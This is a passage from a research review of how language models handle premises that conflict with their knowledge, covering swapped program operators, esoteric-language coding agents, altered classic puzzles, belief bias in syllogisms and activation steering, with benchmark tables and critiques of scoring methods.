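Results from the other models only partly support this explanation. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B also did better under the K rules, scoring 21% compared with 3% under the S rules. But o3-mini did better under the S rules, scoring 63% compared with 41% under the K rules, and GPT-5-mini scored 79% under both. The double meaning may confuse some models and not others. Rewriting the S rules with the words "plus" and "minus" in the calculation would test the explanation directly.

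In a separate task, the models had to list the rules needed to carry out a single statement. QwQ was correct 49% of the time under the standard S rules and 44% under the swapped ones, so the swap barely affected its ability to find the right rules. But a model can often find a rule by matching the symbol in it, without registering the meaning the rule gives that symbol. QwQ's trouble probably began when it had to perform the calculation.

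Whatever the cause, testing QwQ under only one rule system would have been misleading. Its 7% under the S rules is a real failure, but it doesn't show that QwQ is generally unable to override the meaning of "+".

### Judging only whether a program runs

The September 2026 follow-up, which contains those examples of the rules, used a simpler task. A model had to decide whether a program would run or fail and, if it would fail, name the rule it broke. The researchers took 491 working programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty copies of each. The faults were dividing by zero, taking a remainder after division by zero, using an undeclared variable, and placing a "break" or "continue" command outside a loop. The answer is short, so a model can't fail merely because it loses track of a long list.

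The study covered only open models. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the three strongest under the K rules. Ministral and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote out their reasoning, as prompted.

| Model | Human-written, standard | Swapped | Unknown | Random programs, standard | Swapped | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 | 89 | 58 | 68 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 99 | 79 | 91 | 88 | 54 | 66 |
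| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99 | 81 | 72 | 73 | 48 | 24 |

Swapped operators again hurt the performance of the first two models more than unknown symbols did. The reverse was true for Qwen2.5-Coder and for the typical model in the study, so the median loss on human-written programs was larger for unknown symbols. This seems to contradict the results from the main task.

The choice of faults probably explains much of the difference. Only division by zero directly involves a swapped operator, because the swap leaves the remainder sign and all the keywords unchanged. The unknown symbols replace everything, including "break" and "continue", and the models had particular trouble with faults involving those two commands. Unfamiliar symbols therefore have many more chances to cause errors in this task than swapped meanings do.

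Division by zero accounts for one sixth of the programs. A model that missed every such fault under the swapped rules, and made no other new mistakes, would lose about 17 points. On the human-written programs, the three models in the table lost between 18 and 27 points across the two rule systems. Accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap, so the models may have failed on most of the cases where the swap mattered. Because all the losses exceeded 17 points, other errors must also have contributed.

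Some of the errors had little to do with understanding the program. On one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified a remainder after division by zero, but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. The scoring counted this as wrong. Models make such mistakes with long numbered lists of rules whether or not a premise conflicts with what they know.

### Languages that are unfamiliar throughout

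Unknown symbols make a C* program only mildly unfamiliar, because its structure stays the same. Some real languages have unfamiliar structures too. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 problems to solve in each of five esoteric languages, which programmers invented as curiosities. Brainfuck programs are written with eight symbols, which tell the computer to move along a strip of memory cells and change their contents. A Befunge-98 program is a grid that the computer can cross in four directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Shakespeare programs look like plays, and Unlambda builds everything out of functions.

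The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript. With documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than 6.2% of them in any of the esoteric languages. Three worked examples raised the best score to 8.8%. GPT-5.4 got the highest score, 11.2%, in Befunge-98 when it could see its program's output and try again, up to five times.

In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's attempts were not valid programs. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it more often wrote a program that ran but produced the wrong output, for example because it had miscounted memory cells.

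These scores are far below GPT-5-mini's 94% with unknown symbols. One reason is that PLSemanticsBench gives the model a finished program to run, whereas EsoLang-Bench requires it to write one. Another is that an unknown symbol in C* has an exact equivalent in ordinary code, so a model can translate it and then reason as usual. Brainfuck has no variables or named functions to translate into. It does give some familiar signs new meanings, such as ">" for moving to the next cell, but miscounting cells is not evidence that a model read ">" as "greater than". EsoLang-Bench therefore shows how much worse models can perform when a language's structure is new to them, but it provides little evidence about how they handle symbols whose new meanings conflict with the old ones.

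### How GPT-5.4 solved nearly all of them

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (June 2026) tested models as agents that could edit files and run programs as often as they liked. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter ran programs too slowly. An agent could submit up to three solutions to each problem, and a solution had to pass six hidden tests. GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems, or 99.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, and Kimi K2.5, the weakest of the six agents, averaged 11.3%.

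In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often avoided writing the unfamiliar language themselves. Instead, they wrote a generator, a Python program that produced the program in that language. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a generator, which produced a 24,500-character program that passed every test. The generator could use named variables and reusable functions to keep track of the memory cells, so Opus no longer had to.

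GPT-5.4's results in Brainfuck show how much difference each kind of help made. The first two rows come from Sharma and Chopra's study and the last two from the agent study.

| How GPT-5.4 worked | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| With documentation only | 2.5% |
| With program output and up to five attempts | 6.2% |
| As an agent, without generators | 36% |
| As an agent, with generators | 99% |

The two studies differ in other ways, so the rise from 6.2% to 36% doesn't have a single cause. For example, an agent could reuse its notes and files from earlier problems. The effect of generators is clearer, because Sharma and colleagues banned them while keeping everything else the same. The ban also cut Opus from 64 solved problems to 27. GPT-5.4 did about as well when it wrote its generators in JavaScript or Rust, so Python wasn't essential.

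Telling weaker agents about this strategy helped them little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems without help and 12 with written advice to use generators. When it also received a library of working helper code, which contained no solutions, it solved 64. With the same library, GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the helper code but had trouble writing their own, while Haiku had trouble with both.

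### What tools can fix when a premise contradicts knowledge

The agent study didn't include swapped operators, so we can only infer what it implies for them. In the simplest case, an agent has an interpreter that follows the swapped rules, so it can run the program and read off the answer without treating "+" as subtraction itself. The answer would be reliable, but it would no longer show whether the model can reason from the premise.

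An agent that has only the written rules and an ordinary programming language could still write a translator that swaps the twelve operators and then runs the program as usual. The model would have to override its knowledge only once, when writing the list of swaps. Most models should be able to write that list, given how well they matched single rules to descriptions. An 800-line program would then be little harder than a 20-line one. GPT-4 similarly used code to look up positions in a shuffled alphabet.

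Translating the program with a script can also introduce errors. If the script changes every "+" to "-" and then every "-" to "+", both operators end up as "+". An agent could catch this by testing the script on a short program whose answer it had worked out by hand, provided it applied the swap correctly when doing so.

The more serious danger is that the agent runs the original program in ordinary C. The example at the start of this section would then give 20, with no error message. Brainfuck agents had an interpreter that followed the rules of Brainfuck, so a mistake about the language often showed up as a wrong output. Ordinary C uses the operators' usual meanings, so if the agent had overlooked the swap, the output would seem to confirm its mistake. Tools can apply a premise for the model, but the model still has to recognise that the premise requires a different tool.

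Most hypotheticals also lack the complete set of rules that makes translation possible here. Nobody has written down everything that would change if Paris were in Italy. An agent could write a program to work out the consequences, but it would first have to decide which facts to change and which to keep.

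## Famous puzzles with a detail changed

An altered puzzle looks almost exactly like a famous one, and the change usually comes without warning, unlike the explicit rule change in a question about base 9 or a swapped "+". The model has to notice the different detail and recognize that the solution it remembers doesn't fit the puzzle as written.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, built a test called Unpuzzles. They took 97 well-known puzzles and made a small edit to each so that the answer became obvious. In one original, four people and their supplies, weighing 290 kg in all, must cross a river in a boat that carries 100 kg. In the edited version, the boat carries 300 kg, so they need only one crossing. For 64 of the edited puzzles, Malek and colleagues also wrote a version with a new setting and wording but the same logic.

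### The chameleon puzzle

An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

The chameleons can't all become one colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons became one colour, the other two counts would both be 0, and so would their difference. Those two counts would therefore have to start with a difference divisible by 3, but the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4.

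The edited version has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. The purple and yellow counts now differ by 0, which is divisible by 3, so the old argument no longer rules anything out. Pairing each purple chameleon with a different yellow one solves the puzzle directly, since all 47 are maroon after 15 meetings. The retold version has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team.

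Gemini 1.5 Pro worked through remainders after division by 3, as in the original solution, and wrongly concluded that the edited version was impossible. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes", but it also used the old argument. It found that only an all-maroon island passed the divisibility test, but didn't describe the fifteen meetings. Its proof was incomplete because passing that test doesn't prove that the chameleons can all become maroon.

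### Better scores on the retold versions

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for all 97 puzzles and then for the 64 with a retold version.

| Model | Original (97) | Edited (97) | Original (64) | Edited (64) | Retold (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75 | 20 | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68 | 34 | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78 | 38 | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77 | 48 | 67 | 55 | 63 |
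| o1 | 87 | 60 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88 | 60 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 63 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 88 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

On the full set, every model did worse on the edited puzzles than on the originals, although the edited ones are far easier. Every model scored 5 to 19 points higher on the retold versions than on the edited ones. Retelling keeps the logic the same and mainly removes the resemblance to the famous original, so the extra errors most likely come from the remembered solution rather than from an inability to do the logic.

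Malek and colleagues' method of choosing puzzles exaggerates this effect. They told the puzzle writers to keep an edit only if large models still got it wrong, and they accepted a retelling only if the model that wrote it could solve it. Models will tend to score better on any new wording of puzzles that were picked because models failed them. o3's gain of 5 points is about three puzzles and may mean nothing. GPT-4o's gain of 19 points is about twelve puzzles, which is harder to dismiss.

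The answers themselves are stronger evidence. Human readers found material inappropriately carried over from the original puzzle in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 answers and 38 of o1's. Of these, 31 of GPT-4o's answers and 22 of o1's were wrong and almost identical to the original solution. In the river puzzle, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights, got 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit. It then wrote that the group couldn't cross together "because the boat can only carry 300kg" and answered that they needed five crossings.

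### Conditions that a model explains away

Sometimes a model picks up on the changed detail but reinterprets it to fit the original puzzle. In the puzzle that gave rise to the Fibonacci numbers, each mature pair of rabbits produces another pair every month, so the number of pairs runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes the first pair "permanently infertile", so there is only ever one pair. A non-reasoning model got this right, but a reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and used the Fibonacci numbers.

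The question belongs to PuzzleTrivial, a set of 80 questions built on ten classic puzzles. Jang and colleagues collected 16 answers per question from each model and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the opening paragraphs of each answer reflected the stated conditions. The cleanest comparison comes from the four models that can run with reasoning on or off. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on | Conditions registered, off | Conditions registered, on |
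|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68 | 37 | 84 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65 | 38 | 86 | 97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73 | 53 | 89 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 66 | 94 | 94 |

With reasoning on, the two Qwen models identified the conditions more often but still gave far more wrong answers. The judge was crude because it only checked whether part of the answer resembled the reference solution, but failing to read the question is unlikely to explain such a large drop in accuracy.

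Reasoning didn't hurt every model. Gemini's score stayed the same, and the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 38%, compared with 30% for the older Qwen model it was paired with. In Unpuzzles, reasoning models also generally did better than other models on the edited puzzles. But this compares different models, and the reasoning models were mostly newer.

Jang and colleagues also tried cutting the reasoning short on competition maths problems with an added or altered condition. When they made Qwen3-32B answer after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on altered problems from the AIME, an American school contest, rose from 30% to 51%, but its accuracy on the original problems fell from 73% to 29%. More reasoning helped o4-mini, whose accuracy on altered problems from MATH500, another maths collection, rose from 27% at the lowest effort setting to 39% at the highest. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances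 to work out an unfamiliar solution, but also to drift back to a familiar one.

### More puzzles and newer models

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants they wrote by hand to change the correct answer. Leading models answered almost all the originals correctly. On the variants, human graders marked 60% of o3's answers correct, 58% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 54% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 30% of GPT-4o's. Five small open models scored between 22% and 50%.

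The problem persisted in some models released in 2026. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is named Sunday. In the edited version, he rides out on Monday, which is simply the next day. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the nine models and for 100 people, who each answered six questions.

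| | Original riddles | Edited riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 | 86 |
| People | 51 | 81 |

People found the edited riddles easier, as one would expect. The models' errors were mostly needless tricks, such as a horse called Sunday.

Fascendini and colleagues linked these errors to memorization more directly than Malek and colleagues could. They gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the edited version.

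Models that remember a riddle don't always make this error, however. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, but by the study's estimates, Claude looked for a trick in 78% of its answers to edited riddles and Gemini in 3%. The models ran without extended reasoning and had to explain their answers in one sentence, so the test measures something close to a first reaction. It also doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

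Disguising a puzzle lowers accuracy when the remembered solution is correct. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that models solved most classic probability paradoxes almost perfectly, but that accuracy fell by over 20% on average when the same problems were disguised. The paper also tested altered problems. In the original Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant does better to switch doors. When the problem was changed to reverse that answer, several models still advised switching. Memory therefore seems to help models with the original puzzles but mislead them when the puzzles are altered.

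### Does the model think the edit is a typing error?

In all these results, a model that gives the famous answer may be guessing sensibly at what the user meant, rather than failing to reason. A puzzle with one number changed looks just like a famous puzzle with a typing error, and someone who makes such an error probably wants the famous answer. The same explanation is possible for altered false-belief stories.

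Some altered puzzles can reasonably be read as the original. In one well-known puzzle, three ants start at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of the 8 possible cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the PHANTOM RECALL variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the expected answer is 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4, and one wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That reading is reasonable because nobody picks at random from a single option. Jang and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models often assume a typing or translation mistake.

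Other errors don't fit this explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the 300 kg figure for the boat rather than treating it as a mistake, and then contradicted itself. In another classic riddle, the safest room is the one with lions that haven't eaten for three years, because they must be dead. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed this to three days, one model still declared the lions dead or too weak to be dangerous, and claimed that lions can't survive that long without food or water. A model that suspected a typo would have had no reason to invent this. One question included a sentence saying that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and a model took that for a typo too, although a whole added sentence is unlikely to be one.

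The most direct test is to tell the model that the question contains no mistakes. Jang and colleagues tried three versions of this instruction on Qwen3-32B with the altered maths problems, but not with the puzzles. Accuracy rose from 30% to between 36% and 43% on AIME, and from 31% to between 32% and 41% on MATH500. Accuracy on the original problems was 73% for AIME and 86% for MATH500, so most of the gap remained.

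Part of that gap comes from faulty marking. Jang and colleagues print six of the altered maths problems as samples, and at least two have wrong reference answers. One accepts x = −1 as a solution to an equation whose denominator is x² − 1, which would mean dividing by zero, so a model that correctly rejected this solution would be marked wrong. The size of the gap is therefore unreliable, but the instruction's modest effect is similar to what other studies found.

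Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a broader prompt that told models not to rely on memorised solutions or unstated "standard" interpretations, and allowed them to reply that information was missing. This prompt raised the five open models' accuracy by 4.7 to 10.1 points. Even this gain can't all come from ruling out typing errors, because the prompt also told models to reread the question and check their answers. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), which used subtly altered school-level problems in Chinese, reports losses of more than 50% that neither instructions nor worked examples could fix.

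Altered pictures are a useful comparison with altered puzzles because a rabbit with four ears can hardly be a typing error. In *CounterCount*, sixteen models counted parts correctly in 91.6% of ordinary pictures but only 49.5% of altered ones, while people scored 98.9% on ordinary pictures and 97.5% on altered ones. Most of the models' errors gave the usual number. Warning the models that some pictures were digitally altered and telling them to count only what they saw raised their accuracy on altered pictures by just 4.3 percentage points.

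The charitable reading, that models take the changed detail for a misprint, would be more plausible if models were generally good at working out what people mean. *XYBench* (2026) tests this with 8,115 questions in which the user asks for the wrong thing, such as how to extract data from a file with an unsuitable tool. Current models often failed to address the user's actual goal. This is only indirect evidence, because misconceptions are harder to spot than misprints.

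Models probably give some of the wrong answers, but not most, because they mistake the changed detail for a typo. Better scoring would distinguish a model that writes "I assume you meant 13 purple chameleons" and solves the original, which is useful, from one that gives the old answer without comment. Training models to take every word literally would have a drawback too, and *Recitation over Reasoning* warns against making them too harsh on typos. But the premise of a hypothetical often looks like a mistake, so a model that silently corrects mistakes will also discard premises it was meant to accept. The safest response is to answer the question as written and mention the famous version.

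## Judging arguments from false premises

A model may take the changed detail in an altered puzzle for a misprint. Logic questions leave less room for that excuse, because the prompt can say outright that the premises need not be true. The usual test is the syllogism, an argument in which two premises and a conclusion relate three terms. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these two examples:

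- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.
- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

The whale argument is valid despite its absurd conclusion. The rose argument has a true conclusion but is invalid, because its premises could be true even if roses were something else that needs water. The flaw is easier to see in an argument of the same form with a false conclusion: all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects.

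Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Someone with a strong belief bias would accept the rose argument and reject the whale argument. Researchers use the broader term "content effect" for any influence an argument's subject matter has on judgements about its form.

Judging validity is the simplest kind of supposition, because the premises contain everything the solver needs. To see that the whale argument is valid, the solver has to set aside what it knows about whales, but it doesn't have to work out what else would change if every mammal walked. Syllogisms therefore test override without the selective retrieval that the Paris question requires.

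### The same bias in people and models

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, found that people often judge an invalid syllogism to be valid when its conclusion is plausible, which is a form of belief bias. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, found a similar pattern in language models, both on syllogisms and on a task that involves choosing which cards to turn over to check a rule. GPT-4 was also less accurate on Wu and colleagues' logic task when the premises defied common sense, which fits this pattern. Since people who can reason also show this bias, finding it in a model doesn't prove that the model can't reason.

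*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) measured the bias with 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 pairs of premise types. The table shows the percentage of syllogisms that two open models judged correctly when they answered immediately and when they used chain of thought.

| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | With chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, immediate | With chain of thought |
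|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 100 | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 61 | 93 | 61 | 93 |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 68 | 87 | 91 | 99 |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 98 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

They calculate the content effect from two subtractions:

effect on valid arguments = accuracy with plausible conclusions − accuracy with implausible ones

effect on invalid arguments = accuracy with implausible conclusions − accuracy with plausible ones

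The content effect is the average of two differences, one between valid arguments and one between invalid arguments. A general habit of answering "invalid" therefore doesn't affect it, though it does affect some other measures. For Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect was 34.8 points when the model answered immediately and 9.6 with chain of thought. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 21.3 points to less than 2.

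### CounterLogic

*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to nine other rules of logic. Its benchmark, CounterLogic, starts from ten sets of nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. Templates turn these into true statements, such as "All cats are felines", and false ones, such as "Some cats are not felines". The statements fill the slots in a logical rule, and GPT-4o rewrites the result as an ordinary question. The 1,800 questions are split evenly by whether the argument is valid, and also by whether the conclusion agrees with real-world knowledge.

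One of the rules is that if p implies q, and q is false, then p is false. In one example, the premises are that if all cars are vehicles then all aircraft are planes, and that some aircraft are not planes. These premises imply that some cars aren't vehicles, but when asked whether there are any such cars, a small DeepSeek reasoning model repeatedly answered "no". Swapping "cars" and "vehicles" kept the form the same but changed the conclusion to the true statement that some vehicles aren't cars. The model then correctly answered "yes".

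Joishy and colleagues tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They used CounterLogic and five other sets of questions, and told the models to ignore whether the premises were true. On valid arguments, the models averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with their knowledge and 58% when it didn't.

This 14-point gap combines very different results. The average gap was 27 points on a set of syllogisms but only about 4 points on CounterLogic, with averages of 76% and 71%. Two of CounterLogic's nine rules had gaps of more than 30 points, which is enough to account for its whole average gap. One is the rule that if p or q is true, and p is false, then q is true. Both rules involve negation, and the gap was minimal for simpler rules without it.

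Adding steps to the arguments didn't widen the gap, so the models probably weren't dropping the premise partway through. In a separate test with syllogisms, Joishy and colleagues replaced the categories with random strings such as "nsjf". The models did worse on these than on syllogisms with true conclusions, but better than on those with false ones. As with swapped and unknown operators in programs, conflict with what the models had learned hurt accuracy more than unfamiliarity did.

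### Asking the model what it believes first

Joishy and colleagues also tried a prompting method called Flag & Reason, or FaR. It has two turns:

1. The model sees only the conclusion and says whether it is factually correct.
2. In the same conversation, the model sees the whole argument and judges whether the conclusion follows, regardless of whether the premises are true.

FaR halved the average gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. On the syllogisms, GPT-4o improved from 86.8% to 99.7%. The benefit disappeared when a single prompt contained both questions. Joishy and colleagues think that answering the factual question first helps a model separate what it knows from what follows from the premises.

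Another explanation is that FaR makes models more likely to say "yes". Each model's overall accuracy matches the average of its two scores on valid arguments, so the set of syllogisms apparently contained only valid ones. Saying "yes" more often would therefore raise accuracy, mostly on the arguments with false conclusions, because the models already accepted nearly all the others.

CounterLogic includes invalid arguments, so we can use it to distinguish the two explanations. FaR raised average accuracy there by more than 5 points on valid arguments but by only about 1 point overall, so accuracy on invalid arguments must have fallen. Five of the eleven models did slightly worse overall, and the accuracy gap between true and false conclusions hardly changed. At least part of FaR's benefit on CounterLogic therefore came from models accepting conclusions more often.

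### Fourteen models compared

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, using four prompts and three settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. They defined bias as accuracy when logic and belief agree minus accuracy when the two disagree. Bias averaged 10.8 points. Twelve models had a positive bias, ranging from 0.8 points for GPT-OSS-20B to 46.9 for Llama 3.2 3B.

These figures overstate belief bias, because half of the syllogisms use invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and the study counts their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and belief supposedly agree are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they disagree. A model that answered "incorrect" every time would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, so it would appear to have a bias of 52 points even though it had ignored the content.

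The last column of the table estimates how much of each model's score comes from such a habit. It gives the bias we would expect if the model's overall accuracy on valid and invalid arguments stayed the same but did not depend on whether the conclusions were believable.

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Disagree | Reported bias | Expected from answering habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.9 | 43 |
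| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 | 23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | 28.0 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.0% | 82.5% | 12.5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | 1.4 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | −25 |

Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking's tendency not to answer "correct" explains its whole 28-point bias. It accepted only 42.8% of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. So although it is a reasoning model, its result doesn't show that reasoning fails to cure the problem. The same tendency explains most of Llama 3.2 3B's bias.

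The evidence of bias is stronger for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, because answering habits explain only 2 of its 12.5 points. Gemma 3 27B has the opposite habit of accepting most arguments, which hides a bias towards believable conclusions. Across all 14 models, answering habits account for about 7 of the 10.8 points.

### What the least biased models have in common

The four models with reported biases below 2 points were GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6, all of which can reason at length before answering. Size doesn't explain which models have little bias, since GPT-OSS-20B had almost none, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B had a good deal even after allowing for its answering habits. On Joishy and colleagues' syllogisms, the two reasoning models had gaps of 0 and 1 point, compared with an average of 27.

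Comparisons between models can't prove that reasoning made the difference, because the models differ in many other ways. Bertolazzi and colleagues' study is better evidence, because the same model became less biased when it wrote out its reasoning. Poddar and colleagues found no such benefit from telling models to think step by step. However, their prompt also required a one-word answer, so models without a separate reasoning phase had nowhere to write the steps.

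Poddar and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to be less biased. This is partly because a model that gets 99% of the arguments right makes too few errors to show a large difference in accuracy between two groups of arguments.

### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval, a series of contests in language processing, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to reducing content effects. Entrants received 960 English syllogisms for training. The first subtask was to judge whether new English syllogisms were valid. Other subtasks added irrelevant premises or used twelve languages, including Swahili and Telugu.

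Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, got a perfect score on the first subtask with a simple method. They used a language model to help extract each argument's form, then looked the form up in a table of the 24 valid forms instead of having the model judge validity.

This also limits what we can conclude from Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-zero bias. Gemini can evidently keep its knowledge from changing its verdict on an argument with two short premises, which many models can't do. But a table of 24 forms would also show no bias, because it has no knowledge to suppress. Neither result shows whether a model could work out how whales would live if they walked.

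In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) had a model with 4 billion parameters translate each sentence into logical notation, then gave the translations to a theorem prover. On 500 of the training syllogisms, this system scored 95.8%, compared with 84.2% for the model alone. When the model judged the translated arguments itself, without the prover, it scored 79.2% and its content effect rose to 20.2 points. It could express the premises correctly but not reliably reason from them. The notation still contained words such as "bird", so the model's knowledge could interfere.

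Some of the training labels were wrong. In one example, every animal is flightless and every bird is an animal, so there are no birds that are not flightless. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the dataset labels the argument invalid, the same mistake belief bias would produce.

The contest's scoring also makes the results hard to interpret:

combined score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

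Kartáč and colleagues' system had 95.29% accuracy and a content effect of 3.21 points, which gave it a combined score of 39.08 and 19th place out of 35. With only 191 test questions, chance alone can produce a content effect of that size. They calculate that an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would typically show an effect of about 2.3 points, which would cut its score to less than half of a perfect score. Only four entries had a content effect clearly larger than chance would produce. The others may still have been biased, because such a small test can easily miss a modest bias.

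The contest's measure of content effect also penalises a preference for one answer, even if that preference has nothing to do with belief. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) tested a solver that received only the logical form of each argument. It correctly judged 98% of the invalid arguments and 52% of the valid ones, and the believability of the conclusion made little difference. Its official content effect was still 26.3 points. The errors came from the language model that extracted the forms. They were more common on valid arguments because misreading a sentence usually makes a valid argument invalid but rarely makes an invalid one valid.

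In their final system, five combinations of model and prompt voted on each argument, and the system used the solver only when the vote was three to two. It reached 94.3% accuracy in cross-validation on the training data, compared with 93.4% for voting alone.

### Directions for "valid" and "plausible"

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias inside the network. As a model reads a prompt, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. They asked a model whether a set of syllogisms were valid and recorded the activations just before each answer. Then they averaged the activations for the arguments the model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid:

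validity direction = average activations for "valid" − average activations for "invalid"

They found a plausibility direction in the same way, by giving the model each conclusion on its own and asking whether it was true or false. For both directions, they grouped the activations by the model's answers rather than the correct ones, because they wanted to know what the model treated as valid or true.

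Steering a model means adding a direction to its activations or subtracting it. In the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, adding the validity direction turned nearly all "invalid" answers into "valid", and subtracting it did the reverse. Steering with the plausibility direction changed true-or-false answers in the same way.

The directions for validity and plausibility were similar. In the two main models, their cosine similarity averaged between 0.48 and 0.64, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. As a control, Bertolazzi and colleagues compared validity with two other judgements, whether a request is harmless and whether one category contains another. Those similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap between validity and plausibility doesn't arise merely because both tasks have two possible answers.

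In some late layers, steering also worked across tasks. Adding the plausibility direction made a model call invalid arguments valid, and adding the validity direction changed its judgements of whether statements were true. This causal effect is stronger evidence than the similarity alone.

Across ten models and several prompts, greater overlap went with greater bias, and an increase of 0.1 in similarity corresponded to about 5.6 more points of content effect. But overlap can't be the whole explanation, because chain of thought greatly reduced the bias without significantly changing the overlap. Perhaps the written steps determine the answer before the overlap can affect it. Bertolazzi and colleagues couldn't test this because they examined only the activations just before the final answer.

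The bias can also be reduced directly by adjusting a model's activations. The adjustment is the model's average activations when judging validity minus its average activations when judging truth, multiplied by 1.5 and added at a single layer. This cut Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 34.8 points to 7.2, but raised its accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model must have lost about as much accuracy on the arguments where belief had helped as it gained on those where belief had misled it.

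Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the training text, in which most valid arguments also have true premises. A model would then see few examples in which validity and truth differ. Training on arguments without familiar content is one way to supply them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, replaced real things with abstract placeholders in the training data for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then judged 96.34% of the contest's English syllogisms correctly. This result fits the explanation, but a direct test would be to measure whether such training also moves the two directions apart.

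## Combining one false premise with everything else the model knows

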